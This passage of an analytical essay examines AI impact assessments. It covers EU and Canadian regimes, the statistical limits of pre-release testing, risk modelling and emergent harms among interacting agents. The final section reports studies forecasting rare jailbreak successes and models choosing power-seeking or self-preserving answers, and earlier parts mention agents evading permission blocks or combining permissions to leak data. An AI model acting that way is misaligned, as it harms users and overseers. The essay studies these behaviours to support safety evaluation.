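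A month later the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly assessments of Facebook and Instagram. The Commission thinks Meta analysed the scammers' tactics poorly and failed to learn from experience. If it confirms this view after Meta replies, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. That penalty would be much heavier than the usual remedy for a poor assessment under NEPA, which is to write a better one.

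The case closest to a pre-release AI assessment concerns Grok, a chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask for an image of that person undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission said it would examine whether X had assessed Grok's functions before adding them to the platform, as the Act requires (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*).

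If X never did the assessment, it failed to comply with the requirement. If it did one and missed the danger, the method performed badly on a fairly predictable misuse, since apps for making fake nude pictures had existed for years. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large service, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, so similar questions will soon arise for a general-purpose chatbot.

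### How Canada's questionnaire produces a score

The Government of Canada requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, when they automate all or part of an administrative decision. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

Each answer to a risk question adds points, up to a total of 169. Answers about mitigation, such as consultation, data checks and appeals, add up to a separate score with a maximum of 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, it deducts 15% from its risk score. With 61 points it deducts nothing. It then divides the result by 169:

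- 0–25% is Level I, little or no impact
- 26–50% is Level II, moderate impact
- 51–75% is Level III, high impact
- 76–100% is Level IV, very high impact

The level determines what the department must do next, including what kind of peer review to get and how much to involve people in decisions. The government's directive, as first issued in 2019, also required a department's most senior official to approve a Level III system and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system. This resembles the Hong Kong procedure for serious environmental cases.

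Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, and must publish the final version. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The government reasons, sensibly, that the risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development.

Evidence on compliance is patchy. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues published a register of about 300 uses of AI and automation by government agencies in Canada, when the federal portal held fewer than two dozen assessments. The public could therefore read an assessment for only a small share of the systems in use. This gap does not measure lawbreaking, because many tools on the register did not make decisions about people or predated the requirement.

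Since 2023, departments have also had to publish their peer reviews, or plain-language summaries of them, before a system goes into use. There seems to be no public count of how many have done so, or how often a reviewer's criticism changed a system. Without a review, the score depends on answers from the department that wants the system.

### Scoring a benefits system and a general-purpose agent

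Suppose one department wants a program that checks applicants' income and residence and recommends whether they should receive a housing benefit. Another wants to give its staff a general-purpose AI agent that can read files, send emails, write code and use the department's databases. The second department plans for staff to start by using the agent for routine letters, but they may find other uses.

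The government publishes the maximum for each area of risk. The scores below are hypothetical and show how the arithmetic works.

| Area of risk (maximum) | Benefits program | Agent that only drafts letters | Agent used for everything it can access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project (22) | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| System (17) | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Algorithm (15) | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Decision (8) | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (52) | 28 | 6 | 42 |
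| Data (55) | 32 | 12 | 48 |
| Total (169) | 92 | 40 | 143 |
| Share of maximum | 54% | 24% | 85% |
| Level before any deduction | III | I | IV |

The benefits program starts at Level III. If the department earns 65 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the program's score from 92 to about 78, or 46% of the maximum, and the program falls to Level II. People can dispute individual answers, but the shared questions give them a common basis for doing so. The program makes one kind of recommendation from known records, and an applicant who loses a benefit can appeal.

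The agent could be at Level I or Level IV, although the software is identical in both columns. Some of its answers are stable, such as which official is responsible and whom the department consulted. Several others depend on what staff ask for and what the agent does in response:

- **The decision.** An agent that drafts letters may support no administrative decision. If a caseworker asks it to sort applications by urgency, it begins to influence who gets help first.
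- **The data.** The department can list the databases the agent may open, but not which personal records it will combine for a given task.
- **Reversibility.** A clerk can correct a draft letter. Nobody may be able to recover a deleted case file or take back a confidential email.
- **Change over time.** A new underlying model or new tools can soon make an answer about the system's capabilities out of date.

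The government makes this worse by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot describe. But on risk questions, a department that does not know what its agent might do gets a lower risk score than one that has found out. A safer rule would assume the most harmful use that the agent's permissions allow.

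The department could also make the answers stable by restricting the agent. If the agent can open only a folder of letter templates and cannot send anything, the Level I score is reasonable. The department would lose much of the flexibility it wanted, but it could widen the permissions later and complete a new assessment each time it does.

Adding up points is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. The 20 questions on impact are worth 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system with the worst possible answer to all of them, and no points elsewhere, would be at Level II. No real system would score zero in all the other areas, but the example shows that extreme severity alone cannot produce a high rating. The government's descriptions of the six areas include the risk that someone will exploit the system, but not the risk that it will interact badly with other automated systems.

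None of this is a fault in a questionnaire meant for decisions about benefits and permits, but it becomes a problem if officials treat a low level as evidence that an agent is safe.

### Trials of AI questionnaires

Few researchers have tested whether impact assessment forms help people foresee harm. Johnson and Heidari (2023) ran an early trial, described in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, with 38 students in a university AI ethics course. The students worked in teams and were given roles such as product manager or machine learning scientist. Each team completed one of three existing impact assessments for one of two imaginary generative AI systems. The students answered questions before and after the exercise, and the researchers looked for common themes in their answers.

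Johnson and Heidari found preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how students saw the systems' risks and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for preventing harm. The students also criticised the format and content of the forms, and doubted that completing one would be feasible or would do much to foresee and reduce harm. Because the systems were imaginary, nobody could check whether the harms students listed would have occurred. An hour of discussion without a form might also have changed the students' views.

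In a later trial, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool for people who build applications on language models. The tool shows them news reports of related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which they can edit. In a study with 42 participants, people became better at identifying harms by themselves after using it. This suggests that prompts about a specific application can improve foresight, at least for a short time. But the study did not follow the applications into use to see whether anyone was better protected.

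Both trials also dealt with harms that a person could think of in advance, so neither shows whether such tools help with emergent risks.

### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. High-risk uses include deciding who receives public benefits and screening job applicants. The duty will apply to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 as part of wider changes to the Act.

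The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system may affect. It must then identify the specific risks to those people, explain how staff will oversee the system, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market, but does not need that authority's approval to go ahead. If any of the information changes, it must update the assessment.

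The benefits program would fit this format well. For the general-purpose agent, the organisation could describe the first intended use but would have to notice when staff started using it for something else. The law puts the duty on the organisation, which is best placed to notice such a change but may have to rely on the developer for information about the underlying model. Separate rules apply to developers of the most capable models.

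The scope also leaves out critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, where the potential harm is very large. The Act classes AI that helps run this infrastructure as high-risk and applies other safety requirements to it, but exempts its users from this assessment. A grid operator therefore need not assess how its AI affects the rights of people who might lose power, although a bank must assess how a lending model affects its customers' rights.

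### Ball's case against assessing general-purpose AI this way

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argues that impact assessments suit an earlier kind of AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, he criticises a group of US state bills, including one already passed in Colorado, that would require businesses to write assessments for AI that might discriminate in important decisions. He accepts that an assessment can make sense for a bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan, because the model has one purpose, its historical data may reflect past discrimination, and introducing it is already slow and expensive.

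Ball then imagines a dentist who tries a new general-purpose model for paperwork. Within a minute it has automated the forms, built another model to predict patients' future dental needs, and proposed new prices that could raise revenue by 11–14%. The prices might affect some groups of patients more than others, so the dentist probably has to write an assessment. But the dentist does not yet know what the model can do or which of its ideas to adopt. Ball calls this a Catch-22, because the dentist needs experience with the model to write the assessment that is required before using it.

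He expects large firms to respond to these laws by planning all AI use centrally, discouraging experiments, monitoring their employees and keeping outdated plans to avoid new paperwork. As a result, fewer people would benefit from the technology. He would exempt general-purpose generative models from the laws and limit them to intentional discrimination.

Ball wrote before Colorado's law took effect, so these consequences were predictions. Some deterrence is plausible, since Lovo found that strict enforcement of India's assessment rules reduced the number of new firms in the affected industries. Deterrence is harmful when a business gives up something useful, such as automated invoices, but it may prevent a mistake when a business postpones an untested pricing model.

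One reader began a good reply to Ball's essay by commenting that it would be irresponsible for the dentist to make such large changes without knowing how the system worked or whether it was trustworthy. That the dentist cannot answer the questions is therefore useful information, and a reason to wait before letting the system affect patients.

Ball also overstates the Catch-22. The dentist could use the model for invoices straight away and test the pricing model on old records, without changing what anyone pays. After that trial, the dentist would know much more about how the prices would affect different groups, and could write a short assessment of that one use. Assessing each use separately would also avoid having to list everything the model can do, which is impossible.

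This reply works best when a person chooses each new use. If the dentist lets an agent run the office and change prices whenever it finds an opportunity, no one may ever decide to start a new use. The dentist would have to add a decision point, for example by blocking the agent from changing prices without permission. Even then, a small practice would struggle to judge whether the agent could get around the block, and would depend on tests that only the developer or a specialist could run.

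## Theoretical limits on assessing rare, open-ended and interacting behaviour

Even well-funded testing by specialists with full access to an AI agent has limits. A harmful act may be too rare to turn up in tests, and an open-ended agent may do things that nobody thought to test. Agents that behave well alone may also cause harm together. Each problem has partial remedies. Some work only if assessors anticipate the danger, while others limit the damage the system can do even if they don't.

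### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers give an agent n tasks and it never does anything harmful. If the true chance of a harmful act is p per task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

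A popular agent might handle a billion tasks. If it acted harmfully in 3 of every 10,000, it would commit 300,000 harmful acts. If the true rate were one in ten million, the chance that 10,000 test tasks would reveal the problem is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^10,000, or about 0.1%. The agent would still commit about 100 harmful acts in a billion tasks.

| Test tasks with no failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful acts in a billion uses at that bound | Chance that tests reveal a one-in-ten-million act |
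|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95% |

Medical researchers have discussed the rule since at least 1975, because a drug trial can easily miss a rare side effect. The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reported no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

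If testers notice only half of an AI agent's harmful acts, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If their 10,000 tasks are slight variations on 100 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which gives a bound of 3%. The rule also assumes that test tasks resemble real ones, which fails when a criminal deliberately searches for the one request that makes a model misbehave.

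But testers do not have to wait for rare events to occur by chance. Suppose an agent misuses passwords only when it finds one unprotected in a file, which happens once in every 100,000 tasks, and that it then misuses the password 1% of the time. The overall rate is again one in ten million. If testers plant an unprotected password in each of 10,000 tasks, they should see about 100 misuses. This only works if somebody suspects that passwords are the trigger and the agent treats a planted password like a real one. Statistical methods can also forecast some rare outputs from a limited sample.

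Monitoring after release can catch some of what testers miss. At a rate of one harmful act per ten million tasks, a billion tasks would produce about 100 such acts, and the first would come after about ten million tasks on average. If the first were a wrongly deleted file, the developer might fix the fault in time to prevent most of the other 99, but if it were a catastrophe, the fix would come too late.

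Aviation regulators have the same problem confirming very low failure rates through testing. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. To demonstrate that rate with test flights alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they can test.

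### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculation can replace billions of tests, but it can also contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that experts who calculate a tiny probability of disaster have really calculated the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. The full probability is then:

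P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid but allows one chance in a thousand that it has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

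Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One chance in a thousand is the low end of that range. The true rate of serious error is probably higher because many flawed papers are never retracted, although physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

Even careful experts who know the stakes can make such mistakes. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

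Ord and colleagues developed their argument about particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating in New York, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. They calculated from this that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

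The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence of safety because people can only observe a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument, though correcting this flaw did not reveal a danger.

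The later Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a similar worry about microscopic black holes. Its safety analysis combined several arguments. Established theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If those theories were wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes created by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and revealed any danger long ago. If they kept no charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

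Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument still helps if the previous one fails, but they thought the analysis should not settle the question. The world then had about 6.5 billion people, so even someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths would need the chance of disaster to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the combined argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for such a low figure.

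According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black hole analysis, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if his calculation is correct, nobody can be nearly that certain that a physical theory has no gaps.

The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' argument is the probability of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. A bad proof of safety is not evidence of danger. If the reader in the first example set this probability at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would stay at one in a billion. So the result depends on how dangerous the activity seemed before anyone produced the argument. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why people may still drop pencils. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and holding on to it seems no safer.

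The formula is also useful for more familiar risks. The second assessment of the Kansas animal-disease laboratory gave a 0.11% chance of an escape and infection over 50 years, and the official reviewers called it inadequate. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the second assessment was badly flawed, and that the true risk in that case was 10%, far below the nearly 70% in the first assessment. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.11% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, which is 19 times the official figure.

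An AI developer might similarly report a one-in-ten-million yearly risk of catastrophe because its model failed every test of a dangerous skill. If there is a 5% chance that the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, and the yearly risk in that case is one in 10,000, the total risk is about one in 200,000, which is 50 times the reported figure. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other number in their own risk models if they added it.

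*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, which is true of many published estimates. On that basis, it rejects as irrelevant to AI the common objection that worrying about tiny probabilities would let anyone block any activity by imagining a large enough disaster. But if the risk really is several per cent, the correction by Ord and colleagues hardly matters, since it might change 10% to 10.001%. The correction is most useful for checking a developer's claim that the risk is extremely small.

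### Assessing an agent whose activities nobody can list

A company that deploys a general-purpose agent cannot list the agent's activities in advance, as a road authority can for a road project. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and makes ten tool calls, with repeats allowed. There are about ten trillion possible sequences, and testing a thousand every second would take more than 300 years. This count ignores the inputs the agent gives each tool, which matter more than the order of the calls.

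Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, consider it impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The comparison is exaggerated for an agent whose underlying model stays fixed while it works, but the agent's instructions, memory and tools can still change between tasks.

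Assessors can learn something useful without listing every situation an agent might face. A driving examiner cannot foresee every journey a learner will make, but can check skills that matter on most of them. Examiners also know from long experience which skills carry over from the test to ordinary roads. The analogy is weaker for agents because people have much less experience of which behaviours carry over from testing to real use.

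One remedy is to limit what the agent may do. If a shop's agent can issue up to 1,000 refunds a day of at most £50 each, the shop can lose no more than £50,000 a day on refunds, whatever the agent decides. The assessors then mainly need to check that nobody, including the agent, can get around the limits. This works poorly for permissions such as "run code" or "send emails", which cover an almost unlimited range of actions.

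Many companies already restrict what their agents can do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They found that agents that deal with the public typically have tightly limited jobs, such as answering questions from an approved handbook. These limits give companies more control but take away some of the agents' ability to solve problems. Consumers can install far less restricted agents at home without approval from a risk department.

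Assessors could also review each plan before the agent carries it out. A plan is a list of activities, so this comes close to conventional assessment. But agents revise their plans as they go, so an approved plan may become obsolete if the first website the agent visits is down. A person who must approve every revision will soon approve them without reading. Asking for approval only before steps that are hard to undo, such as paying an invoice or deleting a database, would be more practical, but someone would have to identify those steps in advance.

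An organisation that already uses an agent can assess a proposed change instead of the whole system. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with records of past tasks and identifies where a new rule would have changed the agent's actions. If the agent would have acted as before, the record shows the outcome. If the rule would have blocked a step and let the agent try something else, no record can show what it would have done next, so the assessors restore a saved copy of the situation and rerun the task from there. In trials of two such rules, the records alone were not enough to decide whether to adopt them, but rerunning only the blocked tasks led to the same decisions as live tests.

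This approach makes the list much shorter, but the original agent still needs its own assessment. It also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not behave differently in response to the new rule. Small increases in risk can also compound. If an organisation accepts ten changes that each raise the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%.

Under a capability threshold, a developer tests whether a model has a dangerous skill and promises stronger safeguards if it does. In principle, assessors can then rule out a harm without listing the routes to it, as long as every route requires a skill that the model lacks.

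It is hard to prove that a model lacks a skill. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a test can only establish the minimum a model can do, because better instructions or tools might bring out more. Murray and colleagues add that capability thresholds measure a source of risk and not the risk itself, so developers cannot tell from them how much their safeguards reduce the risk. Two skills that each fall below a threshold may also be dangerous in combination. Thresholds therefore seem better suited to showing that a model needs a full assessment than to replacing that assessment.

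### How agents that pass alone can cause harm together

Imagine a town where 10,000 households each use an AI agent to charge a home battery when electricity is cheap.

1. Testers connect one agent to a simulated electricity market. It buys when the price is low, stays within its limit of 5 kilowatts and saves its owner money, so they approve it.
2. All 10,000 households install the same agent.
3. One night the price drops. Every agent receives the same price and starts charging within seconds, which adds 50 megawatts of demand to a local network with 30 to spare.
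4. The price jumps, so every agent stops. Demand collapses, the price drops again and the agents restart. The swings continue until a safety switch cuts the town's power.

Every agent did what the testers had approved. The test could not reveal the problem because one battery is too small to affect the price. In a town where people switched on their own batteries, demand would be spread out because some people would be asleep and others would forget.

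*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) analyses this kind of herding in electricity markets. It also examines tacit collusion, in which competing agents keep prices high without agreeing to do so. For example, each agent might learn that rivals match any price cut, and stop cutting prices. A test of one agent would show only that it sets prices sensibly. The paper concludes that a system can behave badly even when each agent in it behaves well. Its scenarios are built from existing research, so they show how such harm could arise but not how often it does.

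Agents can also combine permissions that are safe separately. A company might let one agent read confidential customer files but not send anything outside the company, and let a second agent email customers but not open the files. Each agent passes its own security test. But if the first writes a summary of the files in a shared document and the second pastes it into an email, the company has leaked the data even though neither agent exceeded its permissions.

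Using several copies of a model can also give false reassurance. Suppose one agent checks another's work, and each misses a certain fault 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 cases, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, both may miss it once in 100. Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can repeat across a whole population of agents.

In the battery example, testers would probably see the swings if they simulated thousands of agents together. But they cannot test every combination of different agents. Fifty different agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each group can interact in many situations. A simulation also includes only the kinds of interaction that its designers put in.

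Limiting the whole system is often easier than predicting its behaviour. If the network operator caps how many batteries can charge at once, the town keeps its power even if nobody understands why the agents act together. The company with the leak could check every outgoing email for customer data, whichever agent wrote it. But these safeguards require someone with authority over the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. In the last case, no single organisation can run the joint test or impose the cap.

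The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more pessimistically that some accidents are "normal" in complex technologies whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. Small faults combine in ways that no designer foresaw. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this theory to AI. If Perrow is right, better assessment will not eliminate such accidents, and it may be more useful to slow the system down or loosen the connections between its parts.

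So far, the problem is mostly a future one. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 few companies deliberately connected agents from different parts of their business. Coding tools that start several agents on one project were an exception. Separate office agents could still affect one another through shared calendars and documents.

### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the *Reactor Safety Study*, offers a more systematic way to look for dangerous combinations. Its two main diagrams are the fault tree, which starts with an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it, and the event tree, which starts with one failure and follows what might happen next. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) thought these diagrams might be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which depend on political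 and economic events as well as technical faults.

The method also relies on failure rates for separate parts, and nobody can divide a neural network into components in the same way. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start with the system's capabilities, specialised knowledge, access to the outside world and possible areas of impact. Assessors take one of these, such as skill at persuasion, and imagine it at the highest plausible level while the others stay the same. They trace how this could lead to harm, then rate the likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over detail because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer to the wrong one.

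Pathway modelling traces the steps from a system to a harm, and it can be done without numbers. Chin, for example, maps six catastrophic risks in words. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Even a simple map like this can help people find places to intervene, such as the model's refusals or the laboratories that sell DNA.

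Murray and colleagues quantify the risk from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They estimate these factors first without AI and then with it. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
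| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $36 million | × 3.6 |

Each change looks modest, but together they more than triple the damage. A threshold based only on the chance of success would miss most of this increase.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection and locking the files. Experts give a range for the chance of each step, assuming that the attacker has completed the previous one, which avoids treating related steps as independent. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

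### Where the numbers come from

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For the figures without AI, they used data on past attacks and asked an expert to review each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they used two sets of hacking tasks and asked how much an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty would help an attacker.

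The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to answer, and nine accepted. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because a single scenario could take weeks or months of part-time work. The researchers also used a language model to play five different security experts for all nine scenarios.

One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that value. The human and simulated experts mostly agreed about the chance that each step would succeed, but disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage. In the ransomware scenario, their estimates of how much AI raised the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

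The conclusions also go beyond what the tests measure. The simulated experts estimated that the best AI of autumn 2025 would increase risk most for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up money or passwords. Neither set of hacking tasks measures how well an AI deceives people, so this conclusion, though plausible, rests more on the language model's general knowledge than on the test results. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

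### What a model adds when its probabilities are guesses

Multiplying guesses can produce very large errors. If a pathway has five steps and each estimate is three times too low, the product is 243 times too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical overall error would be closer to a factor of 12. But experts who read the same reports and share the same assumptions may well err in the same direction.

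A risk model can still be useful when its overall estimate is unreliable. If an attack requires every step in a chain, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the overall estimate, whatever the other numbers are. A defender can therefore look for the step that is easiest to obstruct. This reasoning fails if attackers can easily switch to another route, so the model needs to include the main alternatives.

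Separate estimates also make disagreements easier to investigate. Two people may give very different totals only because one expects AI to attract many new criminals and the other does not. They can then look for evidence on that point. Numerical forecasts can also show that a model is wrong. Murray and colleagues observe that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, there is good reason to revise it. Rare catastrophes seldom provide such feedback, but a model might also predict smaller, more common incidents that people can count.

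The most serious errors may come from omitted pathways, because leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call a coherent scenario a prerequisite for robust numbers in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, so the method cannot quantify a danger that nobody has described. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks and that they probably underestimate the most extreme losses. They expect the method to work for biological weapons and loss of control of AI systems, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it would work for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, which include many emergent risks.

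A developer that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to release its model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes this point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Analysts can also study the cost of a disaster without settling its probability. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

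The precision a developer needs depends on the decision. Suppose its experts estimate that a new model's expected yearly damage is between $10 million and $1 billion. If the developer has promised not to release a model with expected yearly damage above $5 million, it can rule out release without narrowing the range. If its limit is $100 million, the estimates cannot justify a release, and it would have to improve the most uncertain ones or add safeguards until the whole range fell below the limit.

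## Experiments on whether tests before release predict behaviour after it

AI risk models usually start from test results, so their estimates depend on whether an AI system behaves in use as it did in tests. Since 2025, several groups have checked this by making forecasts and scoring them. Most of the scored forecasts concern single chatbot replies, and there is much less evidence about agents working through long tasks.

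### Extrapolating from a small test set

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more prompts than they had tested. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of prompts, typically 100 to 1,000, and define the behaviour to look for.
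2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the behaviour.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a as the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

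Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

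They also tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The predictions were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points on the questions where no instruction in the small set had made the bad answer the more likely one. A model that picks a bad answer to a multiple-choice question may not act that way when it has real tools.

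The longest forecasts in the study covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, but a popular chatbot may receive billions of prompts. The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas real users change their requests over time and attackers adapt to the model.

A later test with more varied prompts had worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. For each model, it forecast how likely an offensive word was to begin the reply to the prompt most likely to produce one. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

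One likely reason is that a large set of real prompts includes rare kinds of prompt that a small sample misses. If one prompt in 1,000 uses an unusual trick, a test of 100 will probably contain none, so the fitted line will describe only ordinary prompts. Fitting a better curve would not solve this if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the unusual ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast. This worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they warn that a model could learn to score better without becoming safer.

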